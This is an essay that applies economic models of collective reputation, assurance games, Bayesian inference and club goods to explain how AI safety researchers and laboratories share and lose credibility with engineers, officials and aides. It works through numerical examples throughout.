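Relying on trust is usually more like betting money than spending it, because the trust is lost only if it proves misplaced. When a senior researcher vouches for a new colleague to an engineer, she stakes some of the engineer's trust in her judgement. If the colleague is discreet, her word counts for at least as much as before, and it counts for less only if he leaks confidential information.

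Vouching for many people can still seem to use up trust, because each additional person is another chance to be wrong. If each person a researcher vouches for has a 95 per cent chance of proving discreet, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten will leak is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Vouching for only five would reduce the risk to about 23 per cent, but she would give up five introductions that would probably have gone well. If she instead checked people carefully enough to raise each one's chance to 99 per cent, she could vouch for all ten at a risk of about 10 per cent.

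Researchers who put shared trust at risk do not always bear the loss themselves. Someone who leaves Epoch for a controversial startup may care very little whether engineers still confide in Epoch, while former colleagues depend on those confidences. This externality gives people like Leong a legitimate interest in what others do with shared trust, but no reason to want researchers to rely on one another less often when the reliance is well placed.

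### A sharing game

A simple model illustrates how one person's conduct could stop a whole field from sharing. Researchers from many groups meet in pairs, and each either shares an unpublished result or holds back, revealing nothing and using whatever she hears for her own ends. The table gives the payoff to one of the pair, in arbitrary units.

| | The other shares | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
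| **She shares** | 4 | −4 |
| **She holds back** | 2 | 0 |

If two researchers share their results, they can improve each other's work, which is worth 4 to each. If only one shares, she loses 4, because the other may publish first or use her result for a purpose she opposes. He gains only 2, because he learns her result but goes without her help. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything.

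The game has two stable outcomes: everyone shares, or everyone holds back. When everyone else shares, a researcher gains 4 by sharing and 2 by holding back, so she shares. When everyone else holds back, she loses 4 by sharing and nothing by holding back, so she holds back. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. The game has this structure only if help is worth more than a stolen result. If taking a result were worth 5 instead of 2, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other person did, and researchers would share only if they expected to meet again or to face some penalty.

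Now let *d* be the proportion of people she expects to hold back. Sharing pays better as long as

4(1 − *d*) − 4*d* > 2(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* < 1/3. She should stop sharing once she expects more than a third of the people she meets to hold back. The threshold is lower for more sensitive information. If a betrayal would cost her 10 instead of 4, she should stop at one in six. People may therefore go on swapping drafts long after they have stopped telling each other about an AI company's unreleased model.

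Suppose a quarter of a large field always holds back, because those people have other aims, and everybody knows the figure. Sharing then earns 2 on average and holding back earns 1.5, so the other three-quarters share. Then one of them betrays a confidence, and the news spreads. One more defector hardly changes the true proportion. But if the others take him as a sign that there are many more like him, and raise their estimate to 40 per cent, they expect to earn 0.8 from sharing and 1.2 from holding back, so they stop sharing. Everyone now holds back, which seems to confirm their fears, and people who used to earn 2 from each meeting earn nothing.

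The betrayal ended the sharing without consuming anything. The unpublished results still exist, and nearly everyone is as discreet as before, but their expectations of one another have changed. The harm a betrayal does therefore depends on how close the field already was to the threshold. If people had expected only a tenth of the field to hold back, the same news might have raised their estimate to a quarter, and sharing would have continued.

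Leong stressed that three people had come from the same organisation. Their departures would be strong evidence about Epoch's staff if each had decided separately, but colleagues who start a company together have made something closer to a single decision. People who counted them as three independent warnings would lower their trust too far.

Hiring for loyalty would reduce the number of people at Epoch who might use information in ways their sources oppose, but it would have the drawback that Epoch's employee described. The game suggests that forecasters could instead tell their sources plainly what they think about AI and what they may do with the information. An engineer who knows that a forecaster favours faster progress can decide what to tell that forecaster, and can speak more freely to the forecaster's colleagues. Sources would stop sharing some information, but fewer people would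 be surprised if a forecaster later changed jobs.

Recovery is possible because the gains from sharing are still there. If everyone resumed sharing on the same day, they would earn as much as before, whereas an overfished stock needs years to regrow. But nobody wants to go first. Written agreements that cut a betrayed researcher's loss from 4 to 1 would raise the threshold from one-third to two-thirds. That would have prevented the collapse when people expected 40 per cent to hold back, but it isn't enough once they expect everyone to hold back. A small group can restart sharing. If ten researchers who know one another well agree to share only among themselves, each can earn close to 4 per meeting while the rest of the field earns nothing, which gives others a reason to ask to join.

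Simply waiting would not help, because people who never share don't find out whether the others have become trustworthy. In *Mafia*, his study in the collection, Gambetta (2000) describes southern Italy as a place where people had failed for centuries to cooperate even when everyone would have gained.

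## Credibility modelled as a common stock

The engineer can test a researcher's discretion one disclosure at a time, but most outsiders never meet the people whose claims they read, so they have to judge a new report on AI by how earlier reports from the field turned out. *Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) treats a shared record like this as common property that every producer is tempted to deplete. The paper is about food sold under a regional name, such as Washington apples, but it provides the best formal case that one member of a group can use up credibility that belongs to all.

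### An equation for reputation

Nobody knows how an apple tastes until they bite into it. In the model, buyers also can't tell which grower an apple came from, so they go by how good the region's apples have been on average. Winfree and McCluskey call this collective reputation *R* and assume that it changes according to

d*R*/d*t* = *γ*(average quality − *R*).

The left side is the speed at which the reputation changes. Average quality is the quality of what the group sells now, on the same scale as *R*. *R* rises when the group sells better apples than its reputation suggests and falls when it sells worse ones. *γ* (gamma) is how fast buyers learn. If *γ* is 0.5 a year and quality stays constant, the gap between reputation and quality closes by about 39 per cent in one year and 63 per cent in two.

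Suppose ten growers all sell apples of quality 0.8 and share a reputation of 0.8. One of them cuts his quality to 0.3, which lowers the average to 0.75. A year later the reputation has fallen only to 0.78, so he is selling poor apples for nearly the price of good ones. Winfree and McCluskey say that a firm extracts reputation when past high quality lets it sell low-quality products at a high price. A firm that sells better products than buyers expect adds to the stock.

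In AI safety, extraction would mean publishing a weak result that people believe because the field's earlier work was good. Say a legislative aide has relied on five evaluations of AI systems, and all five held up. A sixth group skips the tedious checks, and the aide believes its report because of the other five. When the report turns out to be wrong, she trusts the seventh group's report less. The "price" is whatever a group gains from being believed, such as funding or influence over a bill.

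### Why larger groups take less care

The model has *N* identical producers who each sell one unit at a time. The price *p*(*R*) depends on the shared reputation *R*, while the cost *c*(*q*) depends on the producer's own quality *q*. Each producer chooses quality to maximise its profits over time, discounting future profits at rate *r*.

A little more quality costs *c*′(*q*), and the producer pays all of it. But it raises the group's average by only 1/*N* as much, so it adds to the reputation at a rate of *γ*/*N*. If *λ* is what a small improvement in reputation is worth to one producer, the producer will improve its quality until

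*c*′(*q*) = *λγ*/*N*.

The value *λ* depends on how much the improvement adds to the price, which is *p*′(*R*), and on how long it lasts. It fades at the rate *γ* as buyers learn about newer apples, unless the other producers respond to a better reputation by raising their own quality. Write Φ(*R*) for the quality the others supply at each level of reputation, and Φ′(*R*) for how strongly they respond. When nothing is changing any more,

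*p*′(*R*) = *λ*[*r* + *γ* − *γ*Φ′(*R*)(*N* − 1)/*N*].

Winfree and McCluskey set Φ′(*R*) equal to 1. Combining the two equations then gives their steady state:

*p*′(*R*) = (1 + *rN*/*γ*) *c*′(*q*).

The factor in brackets grows with *N*, and producers settle at a lower quality. Suppose, for example, that the price equals the reputation, *p*(*R*) = *R*, and that quality costs *q*²/2. Then *p*′(*R*) is 1 and *c*′(*q*) is *q*. With *r* = 0.05 and *γ* = 0.5, quality is 1/(1 + 0.1*N*), which is 0.91 for one producer, 0.50 for ten and 0.09 for a hundred.

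The lone producer receives the full benefit of its own care. It chooses a quality of 0.91 instead of 1 because it pays for quality now and buyers take time to notice. Ten producers would also do best at 0.91 if they could all commit to it. Each would then earn about 0.50 a year, compared with 0.38 when quality is 0.50.

Slow learning weakens the incentive even when producers don't share a name. If *γ* were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the lone producer would choose only 0.67. Some claims in AI safety are at least that slow to check, such as a forecast of what AI systems will do in 2035.

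### A flaw that makes the result worse

The derivation contains a mistake. Winfree and McCluskey reason that identical producers in a steady state must supply a quality equal to their reputation, so Φ(*R*) = *R*, and they differentiate this to get Φ′(*R*) = 1. But the relation holds only at the steady state, and one point doesn't determine a slope. For example, producers who always supplied a quality of 0.5 would also satisfy it at *R* = 0.5, but their Φ′(*R*) would be zero.

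A response of 1 means that if one grower's efforts improve the region's reputation, all the others improve their apples to match. This probably overstates the reward for effort. If each producer takes the others' quality as given, Φ′(*R*) is 0 and the factor becomes *N*(1 + *r*/*γ*), which is larger whenever there is more than one producer.

| Producers | Quality if the others respond one for one | Quality if each takes the others' as given |
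|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

Winfree and McCluskey themselves use the larger factor when they analyse a single cheating firm. They had also derived it for the whole group, with *γ* set to 1, in a conference version of the article (Winfree and McCluskey 2003).

The right-hand column suits this example better. When the price equals the reputation, a small improvement is worth the same whether the reputation is good or bad, so producers have no reason to adjust their quality as their reputation changes. In *Open-loop and feedback Nash equilibrium in scalar linear-state differential games*, Sadana, Reddy and Zaccour (2020) cite a well-known result that in games of this linear type, players who fix their plans in advance end up doing the same as players who can react along the way. Other outcomes may also be possible, as Boucekkine, Fabbri and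 colleagues (2025) caution in *An integral transformation approach to differential games* that researchers who look only for simple strategies in related games can miss more efficient equilibria.

Each producer has a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose ten producers all supply quality of 0.91 and one cuts its quality to 0.09. It saves about 0.41 a year in costs. Once buyers have adjusted, the price falls by about 0.08, so the cheat still gains 0.33 a year. The other nine lose about 0.08 each, or 0.74 in total. Hardin's herdsman faces the same kind of trade-off when he adds an animal to the pasture.

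### Standards and quality wars

As one remedy, Winfree and McCluskey propose a minimum standard, set at the quality a single owner would choose. In the example, nobody could sell under the group's name at a quality below 0.91, and all ten producers would be better off than if they chose freely. Somebody has to enforce the standard before growers hand over their fruit. For research, this would mean review before publication, which a group can avoid by posting its report online.

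The economist Nancy Bockstael had earlier concluded that minimum standards could not raise either social welfare or producers' returns. Winfree and McCluskey attribute their disagreement with her to her assumption that consumers know the quality of each good before they buy it. A standard should therefore matter more for an official who can't evaluate an experiment than for a specialist who can rerun it.

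Where a standard is politically impossible, Winfree and McCluskey suggest a trigger strategy, which is a threat to retaliate. Everyone supplies high quality as long as the reputation holds up. If it falls below an agreed level, the others drop to the quality they would choose without cooperation for a set time before returning to high quality. They don't need to know who cheated, because the fall in reputation alone triggers the punishment. If cheats would lose more from the punishment than they gain by cheating, nobody has a reason to cheat.

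Cartels use the same threat when they answer a member's overproduction with a price war. But Winfree and McCluskey point out that the effects of a quality war outlast it. Suppose the ten producers start with a reputation of 0.91 and all sell at a quality of 0.09 for two years, which lowers their reputation to 0.39. Two years after they return to the high quality, their reputation has recovered only to 0.72, and the producers who never cheated are still harmed by the punishment. They may therefore decide not to carry it out, and the threat won't deter anyone if nobody expects them to.

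The threat would make no sense in AI safety, because careful laboratories would have to publish careless evaluations for two years after another group exaggerated, and officials would be misled about AI systems in the meantime. Winfree and McCluskey themselves doubt that trigger strategies would work among Washington's many growers, since large cartels are hard to hold together, and think minimum standards may suit big groups better.

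Such a blunt threat is less necessary when members can observe one another. *Collective reputation, social norms, and participation* models firms that can see how much effort their neighbours make, and finds that they may earn more by sharing a reputation. Researchers often know which colleagues cut corners, and can decline to work with them without doing worse research themselves.

### Washington apples and other evidence

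Winfree and McCluskey illustrate the model with Washington's Red Delicious apples. From the mid-1990s, growers were earning less per apple than it cost to produce one, and people in the industry worried that the apples no longer tasted good. Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro had earlier used market data from July 1996 to November 1999 to estimate the reputation of Washington apples, and found that it was still good but declining.

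The conflict of interest is clearest in the sale of old fruit. Apples stored for more than nine months can lose acidity and crispness, so growers as a group would gain from keeping them out of the fresh market. The industry persuaded the state legislature to prohibit most fresh sales of the previous year's crop after 1 October. Evans Fruit Company, a Yakima apple packer, sued, and a judge ruled in its favour in September 2002.

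All this is consistent with the model but doesn't test it. The decline was already known and was the reason for building the model, and the article makes no comparison with a similar region that had fewer growers. Buyers could also choose other varieties, such as Fuji and Gala, which sold for more. Washington's grading standards offer another explanation, because they rewarded growers for colour, shape and size but not for taste, and would have done so however few growers there were. A checklist for AI safety papers could fail in the same way if it rewarded tidy statistics and ignored whether the experiment was relevant to the claim.

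There is better evidence that group size matters. *Group reputations* (Huck and Lünser, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which small groups of sellers built a good shared reputation even though each seller received only part of the benefit. In larger groups, trust broke down. *The Economics of Collective Reputation* (Castriota and Delmastro, 2015) studies Italian wine denominations, the groups of producers entitled to a regional name. An earlier version of the paper found that a denomination's reputation was better the more bottles it produced, but worse the more producers it had.

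The success of the small groups is hard to reconcile with Winfree and McCluskey's model, in which every additional member lowers quality. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Collective Brands* (2011) how sharing a name can help. Buyers may see too little of a small firm's output to judge its quality, but a shared name gives them more output to judge by. In one example, investing in quality costs a firm 0.14 but brings in only 0.12 of extra revenue if the firm sells alone, so it doesn't invest. In a brand of two to five capable firms, the extra revenue exceeds 0.14 and they all invest, even though nobody monitors them. In a larger brand, the incentive to free-ride outweighs this benefit and they don't invest.

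Sharing a reputation can also keep firms from becoming complacent or giving up. According to *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, a firm with an excellent or terrible record gains little from further effort. Pooled records are less likely to reach either extreme. Likewise, a new AI safety group with only one paper may take more care as part of a small, respected circle than it would on its own, but it would have much less reason to do so in a circle of hundreds.

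### How far the likeness to a fishery goes

The equation for *R* contains average quality but not the number of apples sold, so if every grower doubled output at the same quality, the reputation would not change. A grower whose apples are exactly as good as buyers expect leaves the reputation unchanged, and one whose apples are better raises it for everybody. So honest, competent use doesn't deplete this reputation. *The costs and benefits of collective reputation* (Gergaud, Livat and colleagues, 2016) describes the reputation in Winfree and McCluskey's case as a public good, because one producer's use of the name doesn't prevent another from using it.

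Even the word "extraction" fits only loosely, because *R* would fall just as far if the cheating grower gave his poor apples away. He cheats because the price is high, but the damage comes from the poor apples. He is more like the boat that leaks fuel than the honest eleventh boat.

A newcomer can still do harm in the model without being any worse than the rest. When an eleventh producer joins ten, everyone's quality falls from 0.50 to 0.48 under the published formula, because each producer has a smaller stake in the name and chooses to take less care. If a standard kept all of them at 0.91, the eleventh would not harm the others. In the fishery, by contrast, an eleventh boat emptied the sea even though it kept to the same limit of one fish a period. Both cases share the incentive that Hardin described, and publishing less would not change it.

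A rest would not restore the reputation either, because in the model *R* recovers only when quality improves. It then recovers as fast as it fell, though real reputations may recover more slowly. Using thirty years of data on Italian wine, Castriota and Delmastro found that past bad collective behaviour made a group more likely to be stuck with a bad reputation.

The model also depends on buyers not knowing who grew the apple, an assumption Winfree and McCluskey call critical. But some large packing houses in Washington put their own stickers on their fruit, and nearly all research papers carry their authors' names. Jean Tirole's 1996 model of collective reputation, which inspired theirs, lets observers see something of each member's past. *Reputation Leaders, Quality Laggards* (Costanigro, Bond and McCluskey, 2012) models markets in which firms have both a private and a regional reputation.

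In the numerical example, signing papers can raise quality considerably if readers take the authors' own record into account. Suppose they judge a paper half by that record and half by the field's. In a field of a hundred groups that take one another's quality as given, each would choose a quality of 0.46 instead of 0.009. If the authors' record counted for only a tenth, quality would still be about 0.10. Signatures don't remove the harm to others, because even in the first case half of each group's standing still depends on the other ninety-nine.

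Readers also differ in how much use they make of the name on a paper. A specialist reviewer usually knows a group's earlier papers, while an aide may see only a newspaper's summary of what "AI safety researchers" have found. To the extent that reputation keeps a group careful, the group has more reason to cut corners in work meant for the aide.

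## Credibility modelled as inference from one member to the rest

Winfree and McCluskey's apple buyers can't tell whose fruit they are eating. An aide who reads a signed report knows who wrote it, but one laboratory's mistake will still lower her opinion of another if she takes it as evidence about both. Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, ask when observers have reason to draw that inference. They say that a reputational externality exists when better quality in one group would raise the revenue of another.

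Their historical case is the credit cooperatives of nineteenth-century Germany, which were small banks. Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch led a mainly urban association of them, and Friedrich-Wilhelm Raiffeisen led a rural one. Schulze-Delitzsch and his followers argued that the public saw all credit cooperatives as much alike, so bad news about one of Raiffeisen's could harm theirs. They campaigned for compulsory audits and got a law in 1889, but each side went on complaining that the other's low standards were damaging it. Evans and Guinnane were puzzled that the other association's conduct should matter to customers who can see which association a bank belongs to.

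### Two groups and their auditors

In the model, two groups of small producers, A and B, sell the same kind of good. High quality costs a producer a fixed amount each period, and low quality costs nothing. Customers live for two periods and meet a random producer in each one. They know the producer's group but discover the quality only after buying. No customer meets the same producer twice, so no producer gains by making high-quality goods. Each group therefore has an auditor, who can enforce high quality on its members but can't commit to customers that he will. He enforces it only when it raises the group's profits.

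Suppose a high-quality good is worth 10 to a customer and a low-quality one is worth nothing. A producer has four customers each period: two new ones, one who bought from A last time and one who bought from B. Serving the customer who bought from B is free, and serving each of the others costs 2. Money received next period is worth 0.9 times as much as money received now. The cost of high quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, and customers never learn it.

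If the two groups' costs are independent, there is no reputational externality, however badly A behaves. A's quality affects only the customers who will meet A again. High quality brings each A producer one extra sale next period, which costs nothing to serve and is worth 9 today. The auditor therefore enforces high quality whenever it costs 9 or less, which is 75 per cent of the time. A customer who got a low-quality good from A and now meets B still puts B's chance of high quality at 75 per cent, because she can infer nothing about B's costs from A's.

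If both groups face the same cost, a low-quality good from A suggests that quality was too expensive for everyone, so the customer stops buying from B as well. This creates the externality, and its effect depends on what the auditors expect of each other. Suppose high quality costs 8. If A's auditor expects B's quality to be high, he can count on sales to B's former customers. The extra sale that quality brings is then again the free fourth one, worth 9, so he enforces high quality. If he expects B's quality to be low, those customers will stay away. The extra sale is then the third, which costs 2 to serve and is worth 7.2, less than the cost of high quality, so he doesn't enforce it.

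Each auditor does what he expects the other to do, which gives two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither auditor would change alone. Quality is high 60 per cent of the time in the bad equilibrium and 75 per cent of the time in the good one, the same as without the externality. In the good equilibrium, producers also earn slightly more than they did without the externality, 24.5 a period instead of 24 (not counting the cost of quality), because customers who already know that quality is low stay away and nobody spends money serving them. If every customer cost the same to serve, the bad equilibrium would not exist.

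Evans and Guinnane conclude that the externality is not a strong argument for putting both groups under common regulation. Even where it does damage, the groups could in principle settle on the better equilibrium. This is persuasive when each group has a working auditor. But without auditors, every producer in the model chooses low quality, and AI safety has nobody who can enforce quality on a whole group of laboratories. The argument therefore doesn't show that AI safety can do without standards.

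### When a shared standard is credible

Evans and Guinnane also consider a single auditor for both groups. Customers will believe in a common standard only if the auditor has no reason to relax it for the group that finds quality expensive. For this to hold, the groups' costs must not differ too much, and the cost of serving an extra customer must fall as sales grow.

In the example, raising A's quality when B's is already high brings in extra sales worth 18, since customers who trust A now trust B too. If high quality cost A 20 and B 10, the auditor would quietly let A's standard drop, and customers would foresee this and ignore his announcement. But if neither cost can exceed 12, he always enforces high quality in both groups, compared with 75 per cent of the time under separate auditors. The shared standard works by creating a reputational externality, in which a low-quality product from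 A also loses customers for B, so the auditor has more to lose.

The condition about falling costs is harder to meet in research. When anyone can download a report, each extra reader costs nothing, so one group's success doesn't make the next group's readers cheaper to serve. Private briefings might qualify, if the second is easier to prepare than the first. Otherwise a common standard for AI safety would need an enforcer who can commit in advance, and Evans and Guinnane assume theirs can't.

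In Evans and Guinnane's calculations, a group with higher costs gains more from a shared standard than one with lower costs, and a small group gains more than a large one. Customers return to a small group so rarely that on its own it has almost no reason to maintain quality. Large, efficient groups gain least, although they often complain about everyone else. Where neither the externality nor the conditions for a credible standard exist, Evans and Guinnane presume that licensing is meant to restrict competition. *Collective Reputation, Professional Regulation and Franchising* (Evans and Guinnane, 2007) later adds franchises to the model and keeps both conditions.

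### One false claim, with numbers

Customers in this model know whether the two groups' costs are linked. An aide reading about AI usually has to guess how alike two laboratories are. Suppose a reliable laboratory's claims turn out right 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable one's 50 per cent, and she starts out believing that each laboratory is reliable with probability 0.80. Then a claim by laboratory A proves false. Her belief that A is reliable falls to

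(0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.08/0.18 ≈ 0.44.

Her view of laboratory B now depends on how she thinks the two laboratories are related. If she is sure that they are either both reliable or both unreliable, her estimate for B falls to 0.44, along with her estimate for A. If she thinks there is an even chance of this, and that they are otherwise unrelated, her estimate for B falls to 0.62, halfway between 0.80 and 0.44.

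| How the aide sees A and B | Belief in B after A's false claim | Belief in B after a correct claim by A |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Even odds that both are of one type | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Certainly of one type | 0.44 | 0.88 |

In the middle row, her estimate of the chance that B's next claim is right falls from 82 to 75 per cent, although B has done nothing.

The aide expects a claim from A to leave B's credibility unchanged on average, so by her reckoning B would not be better off if A said less. A false claim by A lowers B's credibility by 0.18 and a correct one raises it by only 0.04, but she expects A to be right 82 per cent of the time, so the frequent small gains exactly offset the rarer large losses. Each claim raises B's credibility by about 0.02 on average if A is in fact reliable, and lowers it by about 0.07 if A is unreliable.

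The example also shows two ways that harm can spread. Suppose the aide thinks ten laboratories are unrelated, and a newspaper reports a false claim by "an AI safety laboratory" without naming it. Any of the ten could have made the claim, so her belief in each falls from 0.80 to about 0.76. If the report named A, only her belief in A would fall. Now suppose she knows A made the claim but thinks there is an even chance that all ten are of one type. Her belief in each of the other nine falls to 0.62, even though she knows they didn't make the claim. To prevent this, they would have to show her that they differ from A, for instance that they use other methods.

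The aide may be right to judge A and B together. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2021) describes how, when an undercover report exposed poor hygiene at Burger King outlets in Cologne in 2014, the company blamed the outlets but German consumers blamed the whole brand. The outlets shared a franchisor, so consumers had some reason to blame the brand. If A's mistake came from a flawed test that B also uses, the aide's lower opinion of B hurts B but leaves the aide better informed. Hiding the mistake would protect B but leave the aide less informed.

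She can also change her view of how alike the laboratories are. If B's next claim also proves false, the probability she assigns to the laboratories being of one type rises from 50 per cent to 64 per cent. If it proves correct, that probability falls to 45 per cent. Failures at both laboratories would therefore make a later failure at either one reduce her trust in the other by more.

### Newcomers who pay for their elders

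*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) shows that a group's new members may also suffer from an "original sin" of their elders long after the elders have left. Its main application is corruption, but the mechanism works wherever observers see individual records imperfectly. The details here come from an earlier version, a 1993 working paper of the same title.

Tirole divides people into those who never cheat, those who always cheat, and opportunists, who cheat when it benefits them. Suppose that 20 per cent of a research field never cheat, 10 per cent always cheat and 70 per cent are opportunists, and that cheating means skipping checks. Each year a tenth of the researchers leave, and newcomers in the same proportions replace them. If a researcher has ever skipped checks, an official deciding whether to rely on her has a 50 per cent chance of finding out. He relies on her only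 if he is at least 80 per cent sure that she is careful now.

As long as the opportunists are careful, a researcher with no known lapses has a 94 per cent chance of being careful, and the official relies on her. Then, for one year, temptation is so strong that every opportunist gives in. In Tirole's analysis, those who have cheated once keep cheating because their records are already spoiled. The following year, a researcher with a clean record has only a 42 per cent chance of being careful, even if all the new opportunists behave well, because the official can't tell them from older colleagues whom nobody caught. If every later newcomer also behaved well, that chance would pass 80 per cent in the eleventh year.

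But newcomers have little reason to behave well for that long. Say skipping checks saves a researcher 2 a year and an official's reliance is worth 10 a year to her. She values each year at 0.855 of the one before, because she is impatient and may leave. In a trusted field, she would lose 5 a year on average from the next year on if she skipped checks, so she is careful. In the distrusted field, ten years of skipping checks are worth 10.9 to her today, while the reliance she forfeits from the eleventh year on is worth at most 7.2, so she skips them. The next year's newcomers do the same, and the official's suspicion stays justified permanently.

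In Tirole's model, whether a group remains stuck depends on how those two sums compare. The group can recover only if newcomers lose more from a spoiled record than they gain by spoiling it, and expect one another to behave. In the example, a clean-up that prevents all cheating for one or two years still leaves too long a wait, but three years could be enough. Better detection helps much more. If the official discovered lapses nine times in ten instead of half the time, careful newcomers could win his trust in their second year.

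Once the workers at Tirole's firm have fallen into bad habits, the firm may be able to recover only by dismissing all of them, because it can't tell which ones are honest. A research field can't dismiss its members, but people do leave it, and the faster they leave, the sooner newcomers can earn trust.

The result depends heavily on the official not knowing who is new. Tirole warns against taking this assumption too literally. It fits research poorly because papers are dated, so an official who checked could see that a researcher had started after the bad year, though someone reading a newspaper summary could not.

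The assumption that nobody reforms matters less. In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) lets bad records turn good and finds that group behaviour still persists. A well-regarded group can keep up its effort when conditions worsen, whereas members of a poorly regarded one may not start trying until effort becomes much easier. Levin's example is malpractice suits. A doctor works hard to avoid a suit if patients believe that only the least attentive doctors are sued, but she has less to lose if they think suits are common and a poor guide to how attentive a doctor is.

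Even a person who belongs to no group can get stuck with a bad reputation. *The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) starts from the fact that few people want to deal with someone who has one. Few would therefore notice if that person improved, so it may be rational not to try, although the same person would work hard to keep a good reputation. Similarly, an official who no longer opens briefs from AI safety groups won't find out that the groups have become more careful.

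The overfished stock, by contrast, recovered because the remaining fish bred, which did not depend on anyone knowing about it. In Tirole's model, a pause helps only because people with spoiled records leave while it lasts. In the example of the aide, nobody leaves, so B stays at 0.62 while both laboratories are silent. Two correct claims by B would raise it to 0.84. A reputation can therefore recover sooner than a fishery or not at all, depending on whether anyone produces good work and whether the audience sees it.

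### Free-riding under both models

An economist might object that the choice of model hardly matters, because in both models people who harm the field bear only part of the damage and so take too little care to avoid it. The premise is right. With ten laboratories and even odds that all are of one type, A's false claim lowers the aide's belief in A by 0.36 and her belief in the other nine by 1.6 in total. A therefore bears 18 per cent of the damage, not much more than the 10 per cent that falls on each of ten herdsmen in Hardin's pasture.

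Unlike the herdsman, who responds by grazing too many animals, the laboratory responds by taking too little care. It also receives only 18 per cent of the improvement its correct claims produce, so it may make too few of them. A limit on papers could therefore leave the field with even less good work, whereas a limit on animals would save the pasture.

The amount of free-riding also depends on the audience. If the aide thinks the laboratories are unrelated and knows who made each claim, A bears the whole loss of reputation, even in a field of a hundred laboratories. On the pasture, no change of opinion could make one herder bear the whole loss, because the animals eat the same grass whatever people think of their owners.

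Shared reputation can even strengthen the incentives of someone whose work affects everything sold under the name. Nocke and Strausz model a brand whose quality depends on both a head office and local outlets. If the head office bears all the cost of effort, pooling the outlets' records helps, because together they give better evidence of the head office's effort. If the outlets bear all the cost, pooling hurts, because each outlet's future then depends on results it can't influence. AI safety consists mostly of separate laboratories, which resemble the outlets. A funder that checks the methods of every project it pays for would be closer to the head office.

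### Where the predictions differ

Evidence could distinguish depletion from inference in four respects.

| | Use depletes credibility | Credibility spreads by inference |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | An accurate claim leaves less for others | An accurate claim helps others or leaves them unaffected |
| **Reach** | Everyone who draws on the stock loses | People whom observers think similar lose, and rivals may gain |
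| **Attribution** | Naming the culprit protects nobody else | Naming the culprit protects those whom observers think different |
| **Recovery** | Rest is enough if some stock remains | Observers need new evidence, or the group needs new members |

Winfree and McCluskey's equation has features of both the inference and commons models. Good apples can help other growers, as under inference, but every grower in the region gains or loses equally, as users of a single stock would.

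Successes would test the sign of the effect on other members, and so would failures that benefit one of them. Suppose laboratories A and B disagree in public about whether a model is dangerous, and the aide believes that exactly one of them is reliable but does not know which. A false claim by A then raises her belief that B is reliable from 0.50 to 0.83, whereas one boat's overfishing never leaves more fish for a rival.

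Measuring how far the harm reaches requires comparing bystanders, such as chemical companies after an accident at a competitor's plant. If observers are drawing inferences, companies that resemble the culprit should suffer more than those that don't. That difference would not be conclusive, because new safety rules also tend to fall on similar plants, and investors might sell those companies' shares without thinking any worse of how they are run.

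A study could compare failures attributed to one named laboratory with failures attributed to the whole field. This comparison works best with an audience that knows how the laboratories differ, because readers who think the laboratories are alike may trust all of them less even when only one is named.

Recovery is the hardest of the four to test because a field's members usually keep publishing after a scandal, and both models allow credibility to return if they publish less but better work. It would help to know whether trust rose with the number of sound results or only with time. Even then, an official's successor who never heard of the scandal may trust the field without having seen any new evidence, which in the data would look much like a fish stock growing back.

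## Credibility as a club good: who may use the field's name

An official who lumps two laboratories together could tell them apart more easily if a well-known name were reserved for the careful one. Such a name would be a club good, available only to members. Whether AI safety researchers can protect their credibility this way depends on who controls the name and what it takes to earn it.

### From swimming pools to green labels

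Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share a good such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' dues but leaves them less room in the water. The club should keep admitting people until the saving from one more member just offsets the extra crowding.

Suppose a pool costs 3,600 a year to run, and each member causes crowding that costs everyone in the club 4 a year. With *N* members, each person bears

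3,600/*N* + 4*N*,

which is lowest at 30 members, when dues and crowding both come to 120. The total of 240 rises to 260 with 20 members and 250 with 40. Without crowding, every extra member would be a gain, and Buchanan notes that a club sharing a purely public good is always too small.

In *Green Clubs* (2013), the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash apply this theory to voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms agree to do more for the environment than the law requires. They argue that some firms would run cleaner plants if customers, investors or regulators rewarded them for it, and that some of those audiences would like to but can't tell which firms are clean. A programme solves this by letting firms that meet its standard use its name. The most widely adopted one, ISO 14001, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries by 2010.

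One firm's use of the name leaves it intact for the others, so crowding is no reason to turn applicants away. Extra members can help by making the name better known. But a name that every firm could use would not identify the clean ones. A green club therefore has to care about who joins, unlike Buchanan's swimming club, where members are all alike and only their number matters.

Such a club has to attract members and then stop them from shirking. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat a firm's choice to join and its later choice to follow the rules as separate decisions. A strict standard makes the club's name more valuable but deters firms from joining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, studied how programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency handle this tension. *Government Clubs* reports that the government programmes offering the most relief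 from regulation tended to have the fewest members, presumably because they also required the most of them.

Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, disclosure of information and sanctions as ways to prevent shirking. They cite studies in which ISO 14001 modestly improved members' environmental performance, but also others in which the ski industry's Sustainable Slopes and the chemical industry's Responsible Care made no discernible difference.

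### When membership is an honest signal

The legislative aide can learn something from a laboratory's membership only if careless laboratories stay out or become careful to get in. For that to happen, meeting the standard has to burden poor performers more than good ones, an outsider has to check that members meet it, and the audience has to be able to reward members.

Suppose a club requires its members to have someone else rerun their main experiments before they publish. Membership gives each laboratory funding and influence worth 10 a year. The reruns cost a well-organised laboratory 6 and a careless one 14, because the careless one has more to fix. If every member had to comply, only the well-organised laboratories would join.

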